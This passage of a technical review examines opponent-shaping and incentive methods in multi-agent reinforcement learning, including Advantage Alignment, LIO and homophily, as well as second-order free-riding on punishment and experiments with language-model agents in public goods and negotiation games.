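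In this modified game, selfish agents trained with Advantage Alignment finished with more total wealth than any of the PPO agents, including those with strong environmental incentives. The Advantage Alignment agents mitigated mainly when climate risk peaked, shared the cost, and spread capital roughly evenly across companies.

The Advantage Alignment agents also spent the least on mitigation. This is surprising because selfish agents would be expected to contribute too little, but the researchers describe the selfish PPO agents' spending as excessive and erratic. At least part of the improvement must therefore have come from better timing and coordination, not from persuading free-riders to pay.

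To test larger groups, the researchers started with one company and one investor and added one of each at a time, keeping initial capital the same. They compared Advantage Alignment with two versions of PPO that used summed rewards. One version gave each agent its own critic, which estimates future returns, and the other used a central critic that received information about the whole market during training. Neither version reached the best outcome with more than two companies and two investors. Advantage Alignment reached the same high level of wealth at every size with at least two of each.

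The largest market had "10 agents", but the paper doesn't say whether this means ten in all or ten of each kind. It gives the limit for summed rewards as "> 2" and explains that this refers to two companies and two investors. If the "10" is counted the same way, the largest market had ten companies and ten investors rather than five of each.

The gap between the methods widened because the summed-reward agents got worse while Advantage Alignment's result stayed level. Souly and colleagues instead measured the benefit of adding one or more shapers to a group of selfish naive learners. The InvestESG scaling test has no selfish learners for comparison, so the two trends don't directly contradict each other.

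Still, it is surprising that the result stays level as companies are added if individual influence explains it. Assuming the researchers kept total capital constant, a dollar of mitigation protects the same amount of wealth however many companies there are. In the simplified model with M equal companies, the company that spends the dollar gets 1/M of the benefit. The game then resembles a public goods game with r fixed, where LOLA's shaping term shrinks quickly as players are added. Something other than one agent's influence over another probably helped keep the result level.

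### Shared parameters

In both experiments, the Advantage Alignment agents trained by self-play. In Commons Harvest, five copies of the current policy trained alongside two earlier versions of it. In InvestESG, one set of parameters controlled all the companies and another controlled all the investors. Each PPO agent had its own parameters, so PPO trained more policies as the market grew, while Advantage Alignment always trained two.

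Under self-play, a shared naive policy will still learn to free-ride if each copy learns from its own payoff. But a reciprocator starts out among other reciprocators, as it would among relatives in the evolutionary models.

In the two-round public goods game with ten players and a marginal return of 0.8, a lone shaper had to return 2.25 times what it saw the others give, while 0.25 times was enough if everyone reacted. Everyone does react in self-play, so it largely avoids dilution.

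Holding r fixed is closer to InvestESG, but self-play then helps less, because at r = 1.6 even ten perfect matchers can't make contributing worthwhile within two rounds. Making it worthwhile is easier in InvestESG, which lasts 100 rounds.

*Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* reports that sharing parameters made Advantage Alignment more stable but made PPO worse, which suggests that self-play isn't enough by itself. The researchers therefore compared Advantage Alignment with shared parameters to PPO without them. This is a fair way to compare two finished methods, but it doesn't show how much of the difference comes from the Advantage Alignment rule and how much from parameter sharing. Neither of the two papers reports how Advantage Alignment performs in groups of different sizes when every agent has its own parameters.

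### Access to the co-players' advantages

Advantage Alignment needs an estimate of every co-player's advantage, which normally requires access to the co-player's rewards. In the negotiation game, Duque and colleagues made both sides' valuations public, since Advantage Alignment would otherwise have had an unfair edge over PPO. In InvestESG, training was centralised, so the algorithm could use information about all the agents, although each agent acted alone afterwards. Real companies are unlikely to give competitors the data needed to calculate how much each decision helped the company that made it.

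Unlike Advantage Alignment, SHAPER doesn't use its co-players' rewards, so better information could explain some of the difference from the earlier group experiments. But the PPO agents with a central critic also trained on information about the whole market, and they failed with more than two companies and two investors. This kind of information therefore isn't enough on its own, though Advantage Alignment may use it better. *Multiagent Cooperation through Learning-Aware Policy Gradients* (2025) presents a shaping rule that doesn't assume access to private information such as the co-players' policies. Testing such a rule in larger groups would help show how much this access matters.

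### An early bias towards cooperation

The InvestESG researchers offer their own explanation, which is that Advantage Alignment has a temporary bias towards cooperation. Let bᵢ be the average value of agent i's discounted sum of past advantages. The rule then splits into three parts:

Aᵢ* = Aᵢ + βγbᵢ Σⱼ Aⱼ + βγ (past sum − bᵢ) Σⱼ Aⱼ.

The reciprocity comes from the last part. When bᵢ is positive, the middle part favours actions that help the co-players, however they have behaved. If βγbᵢ = 1, the first two parts add up to the sum of everyone's advantages, which is what an agent learns from in summed-reward training. If βγbᵢ = 0.5, a co-player's gain counts half as much as the agent's own.

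With a perfect critic, bᵢ would be zero, because an agent can't do better than predicted on average. But a critic learns from past play, so it lags behind a policy that is improving. Suppose an agent now earns 1.1 per round while its critic still predicts 1. With γ = 0.9, the discounted sum of these 0.1 errors approaches 0.9. At the InvestESG setting of β = 0.2, βγbᵢ is then about 0.16, so the agent weights each co-player's gain at 16% of its own. To match summed-reward training, bᵢ would have to be about 5.6. The bias disappears as the critic catches up.

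This bias could explain why performance didn't fall as the group grew, because it doesn't depend on other agents reacting. In a public goods game, an agent with this bias learns to contribute once βγbᵢ exceeds (n − r)/(r(n − 1)). The table compares this weight with the reaction a lone shaper needs in the two-round game without discounting.

| Players, n | Multiplier, r | Reaction a lone shaper needs | Weight on each co-player's gain that makes an agent contribute |
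|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.6 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 1.6 | 4.5 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 1.6 | 47.25 | 0.58 |
| 4 | 3.2 | 0.75 | 0.08 |
| 10 | 8 | 2.25 | 0.03 |

With r fixed at 1.6, the required weight never exceeds 0.625, however large the group. If the marginal return is fixed instead, the required weight falls as the group grows, because each contribution helps more people. At a marginal return of 0.8, the 16% in the example above would be more than enough for ten players.

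An agent that contributes for this reason behaves like a mild altruist because of errors in its own forecasts, and it isn't shaping the other agents.

The bias has problems as a complete explanation. Summed-reward training is the extreme case of the same bias, and it failed in the larger markets. A weaker, temporary bias might work better, since it would move the agents away from defection early on and then let each learn from its own payoff. But in a public goods game, contributions would collapse again once the bias was gone, unless the agents had learned to reciprocate in the meantime.

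The bias also depends on returns rising during training. In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, naive learners that start with random play earn less and less as they learn to defect. A critic that lags behind then overestimates returns, so bᵢ becomes negative and the middle part of the rule discourages helping. The researchers derive the bias mathematically but don't report measuring bᵢ during training, so its size and even its sign in these experiments are uncertain.

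In the InvestESG experiments, the researchers stopped training after 70 million steps because performance declined beyond that point. This fits the explanation, since performance would be expected to decline if a temporary bias had been supporting cooperation and then faded. However, they say this about all their experiments, including those with PPO, so the cause may be unrelated to the bias.

### How to isolate shaping

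The most direct way to check for the bias is to remove it by subtracting a running average of each agent's past sum before multiplying, which leaves only the reciprocal part of the rule. A second version could keep only the average. If this version did as well as the full rule in large groups, reciprocity would not be needed to explain the result.

Separating the effect of the Advantage Alignment rule from that of self-play requires testing both Advantage Alignment and PPO at every group size, each with shared and with separate parameters. The separate agents should come from different random seeds so that they don't start with the same behavior. If, as groups grew, Advantage Alignment's performance held steady with shared parameters but declined with separate ones, self-play would account for its success in large groups. If performance held steady in both conditions, the case for shaping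 would be stronger, though the bias would still need to be ruled out.

A third experiment would start with a group of independent learners that all use Advantage Alignment, switch one of them to ordinary PPO, and let them all continue to learn. If the agent that switched earns less in the long run, the others are making cooperation worthwhile for it. If it earns more, each member has a reason to stop shaping, even if the group does well as a whole. The Commons Harvest evaluation with two exploiters is close to this test, but the exploiters didn't learn during it, and the published scores don't include their rewards.

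To compare the results with those of Souly and colleagues, researchers would also need to test the opposite case, one Advantage Alignment agent among separately trained naive learners, in groups of three, five, seven and ten. A lone agent gets no help from copies of itself. Its early bias might make it more generous, but generosity alone gives a naive learner in a public goods game no reason to contribute. If the naive learners contributed more than they did in a group without the shaper, and the increase disappeared when researchers replaced the shaper with a fixed policy that ignored the learners' behaviour, the shaper's reactions would be the likely cause.

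## Who pays for shaping: theory and experiments on second-order free-riding

When only the shaper gives up payoff and everyone gains from better-behaved co-players, shaping is itself a public good. If agents commonly leave the shaping to others (second-order free-riding), groups of selfish agents will do too little of it even where it works. This reasoning applies only when shaping lowers the shaper's payoff and bystanders share the benefit, and neither is true in every game.

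### What a bystander gains

The two-round public goods game allows an exact comparison between a shaper and a bystander. (The calculation is the author's own.) Suppose that nobody reacts to anyone yet, and that player i slightly raises wᵢ, the share of its co-players' average contribution that it returns in round two. Let x̄ be that average after the co-players' next learning step. Per unit of wᵢ, the reaction costs player i δ(1 − r/n)x̄ and gives each bystander δ(r/n)x̄. Each co-player also learns to contribute αδr/(n(n − 1)) more in round one. Together these extra contributions are worth αδ(r/n)² to every player, but each co-player has to pay for its own. A bystander that learns therefore gains more than player i by

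δx̄ − αδr/(n(n − 1)).

The first term is the round-two contribution that player i makes and the bystander doesn't. The second is what the bystander has learned to add in round one. A bystander with a fixed policy adds nothing, so its gain exceeds player i's by the full δx̄.

The table shows the gains per unit of wᵢ for ten players with a marginal return of 0.8, α = 0.1 and no discounting.

| Co-players' average contribution, x̄ | Gain to the shaper | Gain to each learning bystander |
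|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.063 | 0.059 |
| 0.1 | 0.044 | 0.135 |
| 0.5 | −0.036 | 0.455 |

The bystander gains more than the shaper unless x̄ is below about 0.009. Shaping can still be in a selfish player's interest, because the player compares its payoff with what it would earn by not shaping, not with what the others earn. Player i gains from shaping as long as x̄ is below 0.32, the same limit as for a LOLA agent in the earlier calculation. At x̄ = 0.1, everyone would prefer somebody else to shape, but each player would still gain by doing it. At x̄ = 0.5, by contrast, the shaper loses while the group gains.

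A longer horizon makes shaping worthwhile in more cases, because the co-players' extra contributions build up with each learning step. If player i keeps reacting for T steps, values all the steps equally, and contributions don't fall to zero during them, the limit on x̄ is (T + 1)/2 times as high. With ten steps, it rises from 0.32 to 1.76. With r fixed at 1.6, a group of ten starts from a limit of only 0.003, and player i would have to look about 209 steps ahead to reach 0.32. A patient shaper may therefore have reason to shape in one large group and not in another, although bystanders gain more than it does in both.

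### Paying co-players directly

Most research on who pays for influence uses agents that can reward or fine one another, which makes the cost easy to see. Yang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents*, introduced an algorithm of this kind called LIO. Each LIO agent has an ordinary policy and a separate incentive function, which takes the other agents' actions as input and sets a payment for each of them. Payments can't be negative. Training repeats four steps:

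1. The agents play an episode and pay one another.
2. Each agent updates its policy to earn more from the game and the payments it receives.
3. The agents play another episode with their new policies.
4. Each agent adjusts its incentive function to raise its own game reward in the second episode, minus a weight times what it paid in the first.

In the last step, an agent works out how its payments changed each recipient's update and how that change affected its own reward. LOLA's shaping term multiplies the same two kinds of factor. A LOLA agent can influence others only through its moves in the game, whereas a LIO agent can pay them without changing how it plays.

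In the prisoner's dilemma, a recipient learns to cooperate if its incentive for cooperating exceeds its incentive for defecting by more than one point. Yang and colleagues proved that two LIO agents converge to mutual cooperation, and found the same result in experiments. When they paired a LIO agent with a naive learner, the LIO agent defected and rewarded the learner for cooperating. The pair's combined game score was about −3, compared with −4 for mutual defection and −2 for mutual cooperation.

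In the Escape Room game, a player earns 10 by leaving through a door, which opens only if enough others pull a lever and lose 1 each. Groups of two and three LIO agents came close to the best possible total over 20 runs, as did a group of five. Ordinary learners failed, and agents that treated paying as just another action succeeded only in some runs. Ordinary learners have difficulty discovering that payments work because recipients usually change their behaviour only in later episodes.

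The hardest test was Cleanup, in which apples grow only if somebody leaves the orchard to clear waste from a river. One LIO agent cleaned the river, and the other picked nearly all the apples and rewarded the cleaner. Together they collected almost as much as a pair trained centrally to maximise joint reward.

Agents have little opportunity for second-order free-riding in these games. With two agents, there is no third to free-ride on the payments. In the three-player Escape Room, two players pull the lever and the third collects the whole prize, so no other prize-winner benefits from its payments. The five-player version needs three players at the lever, which leaves two to collect 10 each. Either could pay all three lever-pullers slightly more than their cost and still keep almost 7.

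Yang and colleagues also made payments almost free in two of the three games. They weighted the cost of paying at zero in the prisoner's dilemma and 0.0001 in Cleanup, so a Cleanup agent treated a payment of 1 as a loss of 0.0001. Higher weights tended to drive payments to zero before the agents could learn what the payments achieved. In the Escape Room the cost counted in full, but its learning rate was a tenth of the rate for the benefits.

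An agent can also influence a learner without fully compensating it. In a version of the Escape Room where only one agent could give rewards, the naive recipient kept pulling the lever even after the rewards no longer made up for the penalty for pulling it. It had learned the habit early and then explored less and less, so it rarely tried anything else.

### How many players have to pay

In a public goods game, a contributor loses 1 − r/n per unit and gives every co-player r/n. A single player therefore profits from paying a co-player to contribute if the marginal return, r/n, is above one half. Otherwise, more than n/r − 1 players must share the payment for it to be profitable. The table shows the results when payers exactly cover the loss on one contribution of 10 (author's calculation).

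| Players, n | Multiplier, r | Payers needed | Net gain to each payer | Gain to each bystander |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| 10 | 3 | 3 | 0.67 | 3 |
| 50 | 3 | 16 | 0.01 | 0.6 |
| 50 | 30 | 1 | 2 | 6 |

When one payer is enough, players face a volunteer's dilemma over the payment. At least one player has reason to pay, though each would rather someone else did. *Shared rewarding overcomes defection traps in generalized volunteer's dilemmas* (2013) points out that a second volunteer's effort is wasted in this kind of dilemma. When the group needs 16 payers, the players instead face a threshold problem, in which nobody gains by being the first to pay.

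### Why naive learners stop punishing

*Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2021) studied second-order free-riding among learning agents directly. It started with a one-round game in which each of ten players can contribute, defect or stay out. A contribution costs 1 and adds 3 to a pool that all participants share equally, while a player who stays out gets 1. Each player earns 2 if everyone contributes and nothing if everyone defects.

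Naive learners cycle in this game. When everybody participates, a contributor puts in 1 and gets back only 0.3, so players learn to defect. Once most defect, staying out is better. When few participants remain, they share the pool and contributing is worthwhile again. In a group of two, for example, a contributor gets back 1.5. Others then join, and the cycle repeats.

Dong and colleagues then added punishers, who contribute and also pay 0.035 to fine each defector 0.2. When everybody participates, four punishers are enough to make contributing better than defecting (author's calculation), so the fines work as long as players keep imposing them.

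Naive learners don't keep imposing them. The gradient on a player's probability of punishing, minus the gradient on its probability of merely contributing, is

−(k/n) × (the sum of the other players' probabilities of defecting),

where k = 0.35. The main text of the paper leaves out the factor 1/n, but the appendix includes it, and the sign is the same either way. If the others each defect half the time, the difference is −0.16. Punishers lose ground to mere contributors as long as anyone might defect, and if nobody defects, nothing brings the punishers back. When too few are left, defection pays again. Dong and colleagues found no starting point from which the group reached stable cooperation, and some groups would cycle forever.

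This result doesn't depend on having bystanders, because the same expression is negative even with two players, when nobody else could do the punishing. A naive learner stops punishing because it treats its co-players' policies as fixed, so it accounts for the payoff it loses by imposing a fine but not for the fine's effect on what they learn. The formula therefore explains why naive learners won't sustain costly punishment, but it doesn't show whether shapers would leave the punishing to one another.

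An appendix to the paper is more informative about shapers. It considers a player who anticipates the others' next learning step, in a version of the game where nobody can stay out. Rearranging the formula, a player who doesn't yet punish gains by starting if the others' average probability of defecting, after that step, is below

αpb/(nk),

where α is their step size, p = 2 sets the size of the fine and b = 3 is what a contribution adds to the pool. With α = 0.1, the limit is 17% for ten players, 43% for four and 4% for forty. If b grows in proportion to the group, the limit stays the same. A player that looks ahead therefore has a selfish reason to punish while defection is fairly rare, but not when it is widespread and punishing costs more.

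In this model, each punisher also reduces the number of defectors the others have to fine, so the others lose less by punishing. Having several punishers in a group may therefore lead more players to punish, contrary to the free-rider argument. Dong and colleagues point out that the sign of the incentive depends on the learning rate, and they don't solve the case in which every player anticipates the others.

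### Punishing those who do not punish

Punishers can also fine players who contribute but don't punish. In the one-round game, this gives punishers an advantage over players who only contribute, once there are enough punishers to impose substantial fines. If everyone participates, a player does better by punishing than by defecting or only contributing when at least five of its nine co-players punish (author's calculation). Stable cooperation then becomes possible, but only one of three simulated runs reached it. The other two fell back into the old cycle.

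This version of the game leaves out an obvious way to cheat. A player could spend less on enforcement by fining defectors but not those who contribute without fining anyone. The model therefore can't show whether such third-order free-riders would undermine the arrangement.

### Cleanup and Harvest with up to ten agents

Dong and colleagues next tested agents that learn by trial and error whom to reward or fine. They used Cleanup with three, five and ten agents, and Harvest, in which apples regrow more slowly when agents pick too many. After each move, an agent could reward, fine or ignore each of the others, giving up a tenth of the amount of any reward or fine. It learned these choices from its own game reward minus what it gave up. When agents also counted the rewards they received from others, they learned to hand out rewards regardless of what anyone did.

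LIO learned to cooperate in Cleanup with three agents within two million steps, but was less effective with more agents. Agents trained to dislike inequality had unstable results in Cleanup with five agents and failed to cooperate in Harvest with ten. Dong and colleagues' method, which adds a remedy described below, reached stable cooperation in about five million steps. Without the remedy, it performed worse than every other method tested in Cleanup with five and ten agents. Each result comes from five runs.

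In one run with five agents, some agents began to reward cleaners after about two million steps, while others picked apples without rewarding anyone. The group's total reward then rose and fell repeatedly. In the three-agent game, rewards to cleaners also fluctuated sharply without the remedy. These results look like second-order free-riding and are the closest thing to a direct observation of it among learning agents.

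LIO's decline is weaker evidence, partly because the number of agents was not the only difference between the games. The larger Cleanup groups also played on larger maps, with slower-growing apples and episodes twice as long as in the three-agent game. The researchers also appear to have kept LIO's default cost weight, since they mention raising it to 0.1 only for a modified version. At the default of 0.0001, an agent saves almost nothing by leaving the payments to others. LIO may have failed because its agents couldn't tell which payments had helped, or because the payments were too small for the game.

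Altmann, Phan and colleagues (2026) also found, in *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards*, that LIO performed worse than the best methods in larger groups, with four agents in the Coin Game and twelve in Harvest. In a prisoner's dilemma, LIO agents cooperated at the original payoffs but not when all payoffs were multiplied by the same factor, which doesn't change the players' incentives. This sensitivity to scale is another reason to doubt that free-riding explains all of LIO's poor performance.

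### A built-in tendency to imitate

Dong and colleagues propose homophily, the tendency of similar individuals to associate, as a remedy. In their version, agents who behave alike in the game should also reward and punish alike. Contributors and punishers both contribute in the one-round game, so the rule switches players from the less common of these two strategies to the more common one with 20% probability. Once punishers are in the majority, this can outweigh the small payoff advantage of not punishing. As the researchers strengthened the tendency, the share of starting points that led to cooperation rose, then levelled off at about 40%.

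The rule can also work against punishment when contributors who don't punish outnumber punishers. It then turns the remaining punishers into mere contributors, which speeds up the collapse. It also doesn't remove the endless cycles that start from other points.

In Cleanup and Harvest, an algorithm groups agents by how much they have recently harvested and cleaned. An extra term in each agent's training then encourages it to treat third parties the way the rest of its group does. If one apple-picker starts giving rewards to cleaners, the others learn to do the same. In the five-agent run, three apple-pickers ended up steadily giving rewards to two cleaners.

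The experiments show that the term stabilises cooperation, but it may not do so by stopping free-riders. Learning to imitate useful payments is easier than discovering them alone, so the term could help even if no agent had an incentive to free-ride. A test in which payments cost nothing would help separate the two effects. If the term helped just as much there, easier learning would be the better explanation.

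A more basic problem is that the designers imposed the term. Suppose one of the three apple-pickers could delete it and stop paying. If all three had paid equally, the cleaners would still receive two thirds of their income. If they kept cleaning, the picker that deleted the term would gain by saving its share of the payments. Dong and colleagues say that homophily avoids higher-order dilemmas, but they don't explain why a selfish agent, or a developer acting for one, would keep the term.

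### Other ways to divide the cost

Letting players opt out sometimes restarts cooperation, but it doesn't protect punishers in the model above, where everyone could stay out and punishment still collapsed. People respond better to a related choice. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment by Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach in which participants chose each round between a group that allowed rewards and punishments and one that didn't. Many avoided the group with sanctions at first, but about 93% had joined it by the end. *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026) cites earlier work by Fehr and Gächter showing that peer punishment sustains cooperation among people, who evidently pay to punish when a naive learner would not.

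A group can also pool its resources and have an institution do the punishing. If everyone must pay into the pool, no one saves anything by leaving enforcement to others, but if payment is voluntary, players can free-ride on the pool as they would on any other public good. In an evolutionary model of such institutions, *Co-evolution of social reward and punishment under institutional interventions* (2026) found that punishing defectors preserved the most cooperation, while punishing the players who enforced cooperation nearly eliminated it. Even the best policy only slowed the decline, retaining less than a third of the initial cooperation in the runs that tracked cooperation over time.

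The problem disappears if a single party has enough at stake to pay for all the shaping. *Microeconomic Foundations of Multi-Agent Learning* (2026) simulated a learner that takes a polluting shortcut and a principal harmed by the pollution. With a fixed subsidy for the cleaner route, the learner took that route more often and pollution fell. *Incentive Design for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) studies one leader who pays many followers, such as a ride-sharing platform offering discounts to passengers, and weighs the benefit of influencing them against the cost. In both cases there is only one potential payer, so it has no other payer to free-ride on.

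Contracts could create a similar situation among equals. In the ten-player example with r = 3, three players could each promise to pay a third of the compensation on condition that the other two do the same. The contract then fails if any of them refuses, and each gains 0.67 if all three sign. But a player who persuades three others to sign gains 3, so the players may still compete to stay out of the contract.

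Enforcement can even benefit the enforcer. In Altmann and colleagues' DRIVE method, an agent that does at least as well as it expected sends its reward to its neighbours. Each neighbour replies with the difference between its own average reward and the reward it received in the message, and both adjust their rewards accordingly. In a prisoner's dilemma, this swaps the payoffs of a lone defector and the cooperator it exploits, so the defector gets −3 and the cooperator gets 0. The penalty depends on the worst-off neighbour, so it doesn't shrink as the group grows.

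Agents still need a reason to follow the procedure. The penalty comes only in reply to an announcement, so a defector that stays silent keeps its full payoff unless others make announcements to it. A victim that is doing worse than expected doesn't make one. Altmann and colleagues concede that a silent defector may escape punishment for a while, but argue that it loses the benefits of the exchange. In the prisoner's dilemma those benefits seem small, because cooperators exchange nothing when they earn the same. As with homophily, the method keeps the burden of enforcement low by assuming that everyone has adopted it.

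### Language-model agents

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues repeated Gürerk and colleagues' experiment with seven language-model agents at a time over 15 rounds. In each round, an agent chose a group with or without sanctions and contributed up to 20 tokens. In the group with sanctions, an agent could spend one token to give another agent one token or take away three. The models, from 2024 and early 2025, are now several generations old.

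| Agents | Average contribution | Chose the group with sanctions | Punishments per reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 18.3 | 93% in the final periods | 1.66 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 97.5% | 0.00 |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 11.1 | 100% | 0.71 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28% | 0.60 |

Llama-3.3-70B contributed as much as people did but relied almost entirely on rewards. The o1-mini agents mostly avoided the group with sanctions and often contributed nothing. But an agent could join that group without paying for enforcement, and we can't tell from the ratio of punishments to rewards who paid or whether those agents earned less. The results therefore measure the models' willingness to accept sanctions more than their willingness to pay for enforcement.

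Later studies suggest that language models don't use costly punishment as people do. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) compared agents with people in a four-player public goods game. The option to punish raised people's contributions but not the agents', and agents who contributed more received more punishment. In *Internal vs. External* (2026), agents discussed rules for their group in 30 runs, and no agent proposed that members pay to punish one another. They instead proposed penalties run by an overseer, so no member would have to volunteer to punish. An evolutionary search in the same study produced a rule for peer punishment.

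Even willing punishers can fail to stop defection if the fines are too small. *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies* (2025) assigned agents fixed strategies, including punishing both defectors and agents who didn't punish. The agents followed them reliably, but when the study didn't specify the size and cost of the fines, defectors had taken over by the second iteration.

### Shaping through ordinary play

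A shaper that can't make payments can influence others only through its moves in the game, which changes who bears the cost. In a public goods game, retaliating by withholding a contribution raises a player's own payoff immediately, so the player saves nothing in the short run by leaving retaliation to others. Contributing to encourage others is costly, but a player who refuses to do it is an ordinary defector, and reciprocators can respond in later rounds. When players can pay for incentives, someone who contributes but never pays for them is harder to detect because they look like a cooperator.

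Second-order free-riding through ordinary play should therefore be less stable than free-riding on payments when the game is long and players can see what others contribute. But retaliation can set off further retaliation, and a player who retaliates may lose more in later rounds than it saved by retaliating. The two-round example includes only what a player gives up to reward others, so it can't show which effect is larger.

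Shaping also involves no net loss of reward if the shaper exploits its co-players. In Souly and colleagues' experiments on the prisoner's dilemma and the snowdrift game, shapers took most of their gains from the learners, so they weren't giving up reward to benefit bystanders. Those experiments are the nearest to a direct test, but the shapers trained in fixed groups that evolved together, and the researchers didn't measure whether a shaper shaped less when other shapers were present. In the three-player tragedy of the commons, one shaper cooperated and another defected. The defector may have been free-riding on its partner, or the split may simply have been an efficient way to fill a quota of two.

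*Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents* (2024) gives agents, called Reciprocators, an internal reward for returning the help or harm that others have done them. Reciprocators encourage simultaneous learners to cooperate without making payments, and they resisted exploitation by more sophisticated shapers. But the designers build in this motive, as they do with homophily, so the results show what Reciprocators can achieve, not whether selfish agents would choose to become Reciprocators.

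Free-riding without payments occurs in larger groups of learners. In *Model-free conventions in multi-agent reinforcement learning with heterogeneous preferences*, Köster, McKee and colleagues (2020) trained 24 independent agents in a world where berries ripen faster if more of them are the same colour. Replanting berries benefits everyone but takes time that an agent could spend eating. The agents established shared colours, sometimes against their own tastes, despite difficulty getting started and an incentive to leave the planting to others. However, they were free-riding on planting, and none of them was trying to influence what the others learned.

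Researchers could measure second-order free-riding on shaping by training a shaper on its own payoff, first among naive learners and then with shapers from separate runs replacing some of those learners. They would compare how strongly its moves respond to the same behaviour by a naive learner in each group. If it responded less strongly in the second group and earned more than the other shapers, that would suggest it was leaving the shaping to them. No published experiment appears to have made this comparison.

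## Learners met one at a time: what pairwise experiments add

Second-order free-riding cannot arise in most shaping experiments from 2025 and 2026, because only two agents play in each match. An agent may meet many co-players during training, but it meets them one at a time. Four of these studies report some of the clearest shaping results so far. None of the four tested three or more simultaneous players, although their formal definitions allow more than two.

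In a pair, retaliation always affects the co-player it is meant to punish, and that co-player has nobody else to respond to. Facing a variety of co-players is a separate difficulty, because the agent has to work out whether it is playing with, for example, an unconditional cooperator or a naive learner, and treat each differently. An agent could become very good at this and still have no way to punish one free-rider in a group of five.

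Pairwise results apply most directly to groups whose members deal with one another separately, such as a manufacturer negotiating with each of its nine suppliers. Even in such groups, a shaper can have less influence than in these experiments, where the learner it tries to influence usually faces it match after match. A learner that met ten co-players in rotation and trained one policy on all those matches would get only a tenth of its experience from each.

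### Language models that shape a learner

*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* used gemma-2-2b-it, a small language model from Google, as both shaper and co-player. The two agents played repeated games with two possible moves, in episodes of 20 rounds. As in SHAPER's training, the naive co-player updated after every episode and the shaper only after each trial of five episodes. The shaper's prompt gave the latest moves and a running count of how often each combination of moves had occurred in the trial. The shaper didn't need the co-player's parameters.

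In this version of the prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation gives each player 3, mutual defection gives each 1, and a lone defector gets 4 while its co-player gets 0. Two naive learners ended up with 1 each. The shaper averaged 3.96 and its co-player 0.10, so the co-player nearly always cooperated with an agent that nearly always defected. A naive learner that received similar counts within each episode still ended up in mutual defection, so the extra information in the prompt doesn't explain the shaper's result. However, the scores come from matches played after training had stopped. A co-player that kept learning might eventually have tried defecting and found that it scored higher.

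Shaping benefited both players in the stag hunt. Without a shaper, 90% of runs settled on hunting hare, and players averaged 1.30. With a shaper, both players averaged 3.96 out of a possible 4.

The researchers also varied the co-player's starting policy by changing the letters that represented the two moves. This produced co-players that initially cooperated about 75%, 50% or 25% of the time. The shapers earned at least 3.95 against each, though the least cooperative co-players needed encouragement for longer. The method therefore works against several kinds of co-player, but each had its own shaper, trained from scratch with its own settings, so the experiment doesn't show that a single shaper could handle them all.

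A shaper in a group could also work without knowing its co-players' parameters, but with five players it would have to track 32 combinations of moves. If it recorded only its own move and how many others cooperated, it would have just ten combinations to track, but it wouldn't know which players had cooperated.

### Advantage Alignment in conversation

*Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, a somewhat larger model from Alibaba, with Advantage Alignment. The most demanding of its three games was Trust-and-Split, in which two players divide ten coins in each of ten rounds. Each player privately receives rock, paper or scissors. Each coin is worth 10 to the player with the winning hand and 1 to the other. The players exchange messages, then each proposes how many coins to keep. If the player with the winning hand always takes every coin,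 the two average 50 a round. If both always demand every coin, they split the coins equally and average 27.5.

The table shows payoffs averaged over eight training seeds. The greedy agents learned only from their own rewards, and the summed-reward agents learned to maximise the pair's total reward.

| Pairing | Payoff to the first agent | Payoff to the second agent |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy with greedy | 27.5 | 27.5 |
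| Summed-reward with summed-reward | 49.9 | 49.9 |
| Summed-reward with greedy | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment with itself | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Advantage Alignment with greedy | 26.2 | 30.0 |
| Advantage Alignment with summed-reward | 44.9 | 37.1 |

Advantage Alignment gave up some of the gains from full cooperation but lost little to greedy agents. It also exploited unconditional cooperators. Two of the eight seeds became greedy, so the averages combine two different behaviors.

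The researchers then froze the trained agents and trained a new naive learner against each one, and these learners came to cooperate. Naive learners trained against a frozen GPT-OSS-120B, an open model released by OpenAI in 2025, learned to exploit it instead, sometimes by claiming that scissors beat rock. Since the co-player was frozen in both cases, only its reactions during the game could have taught the learner to cooperate or exploit. An agent can therefore shape a learner without tracking its progress, as long as it reciprocates reliably.

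In one published conversation, the Advantage Alignment agent demanded more coins after its co-player had been greedy, then cooperated again once the co-player did. This retaliation hurt only the greedy player, but in a shared pool it would also hurt bystanders.

Training against varied co-players could carry over more easily. In half of their training games, the agents faced earlier versions of themselves. Without these opponents, the average payoff in a related game without messages fell from 111 to 83, about what greedy agents earn. But variety wasn't enough by itself, since agents that faced earlier versions of themselves but trained without the Advantage Alignment term became greedy in all three games. Once trained, the agents don't need to see a co-player's rewards, but training requires the co-player's advantages.

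### Cooperation from a mixed pool

Varying the co-players had a larger effect in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026), which used no special shaping rule. The agents were small recurrent networks that played the prisoner's dilemma in 100-round episodes and could remember the whole episode. Each agent played half its episodes against another learning agent and half against fixed players with randomly drawn memory-one strategies, without being told which kind it was facing.

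Agents trained in this way learned to cooperate with each other, both with a standard reinforcement learning algorithm and a new one that plans using a learned model of the game. When the researchers removed the fixed players or told the agents who they were facing, the agents ended up defecting against each other. Each result covers ten random seeds.

Weis and colleagues explain this through extortion and tested each step of the explanation separately:

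1. An agent trained only against random fixed players learned to identify its co-player's strategy during an episode and respond to it. This is in-context learning, in which an agent adapts through its memory while its parameters stay the same.
2. The researchers froze that agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned extortion, because its co-player adapted to harsh treatment by cooperating on unequal terms.
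3. They then trained two extortioners against each other. Each one's pressure made the other more cooperative, first within episodes and then in its learned policy.

An agent that already knows whom it is facing has less reason to adapt during an episode, so other agents are less able to extort it. This would explain why identifying the co-players to the agents eliminated cooperation. Cooperation between extortioners was less reliable with the standard algorithm, since some pairs began to cooperate and later returned to defection.

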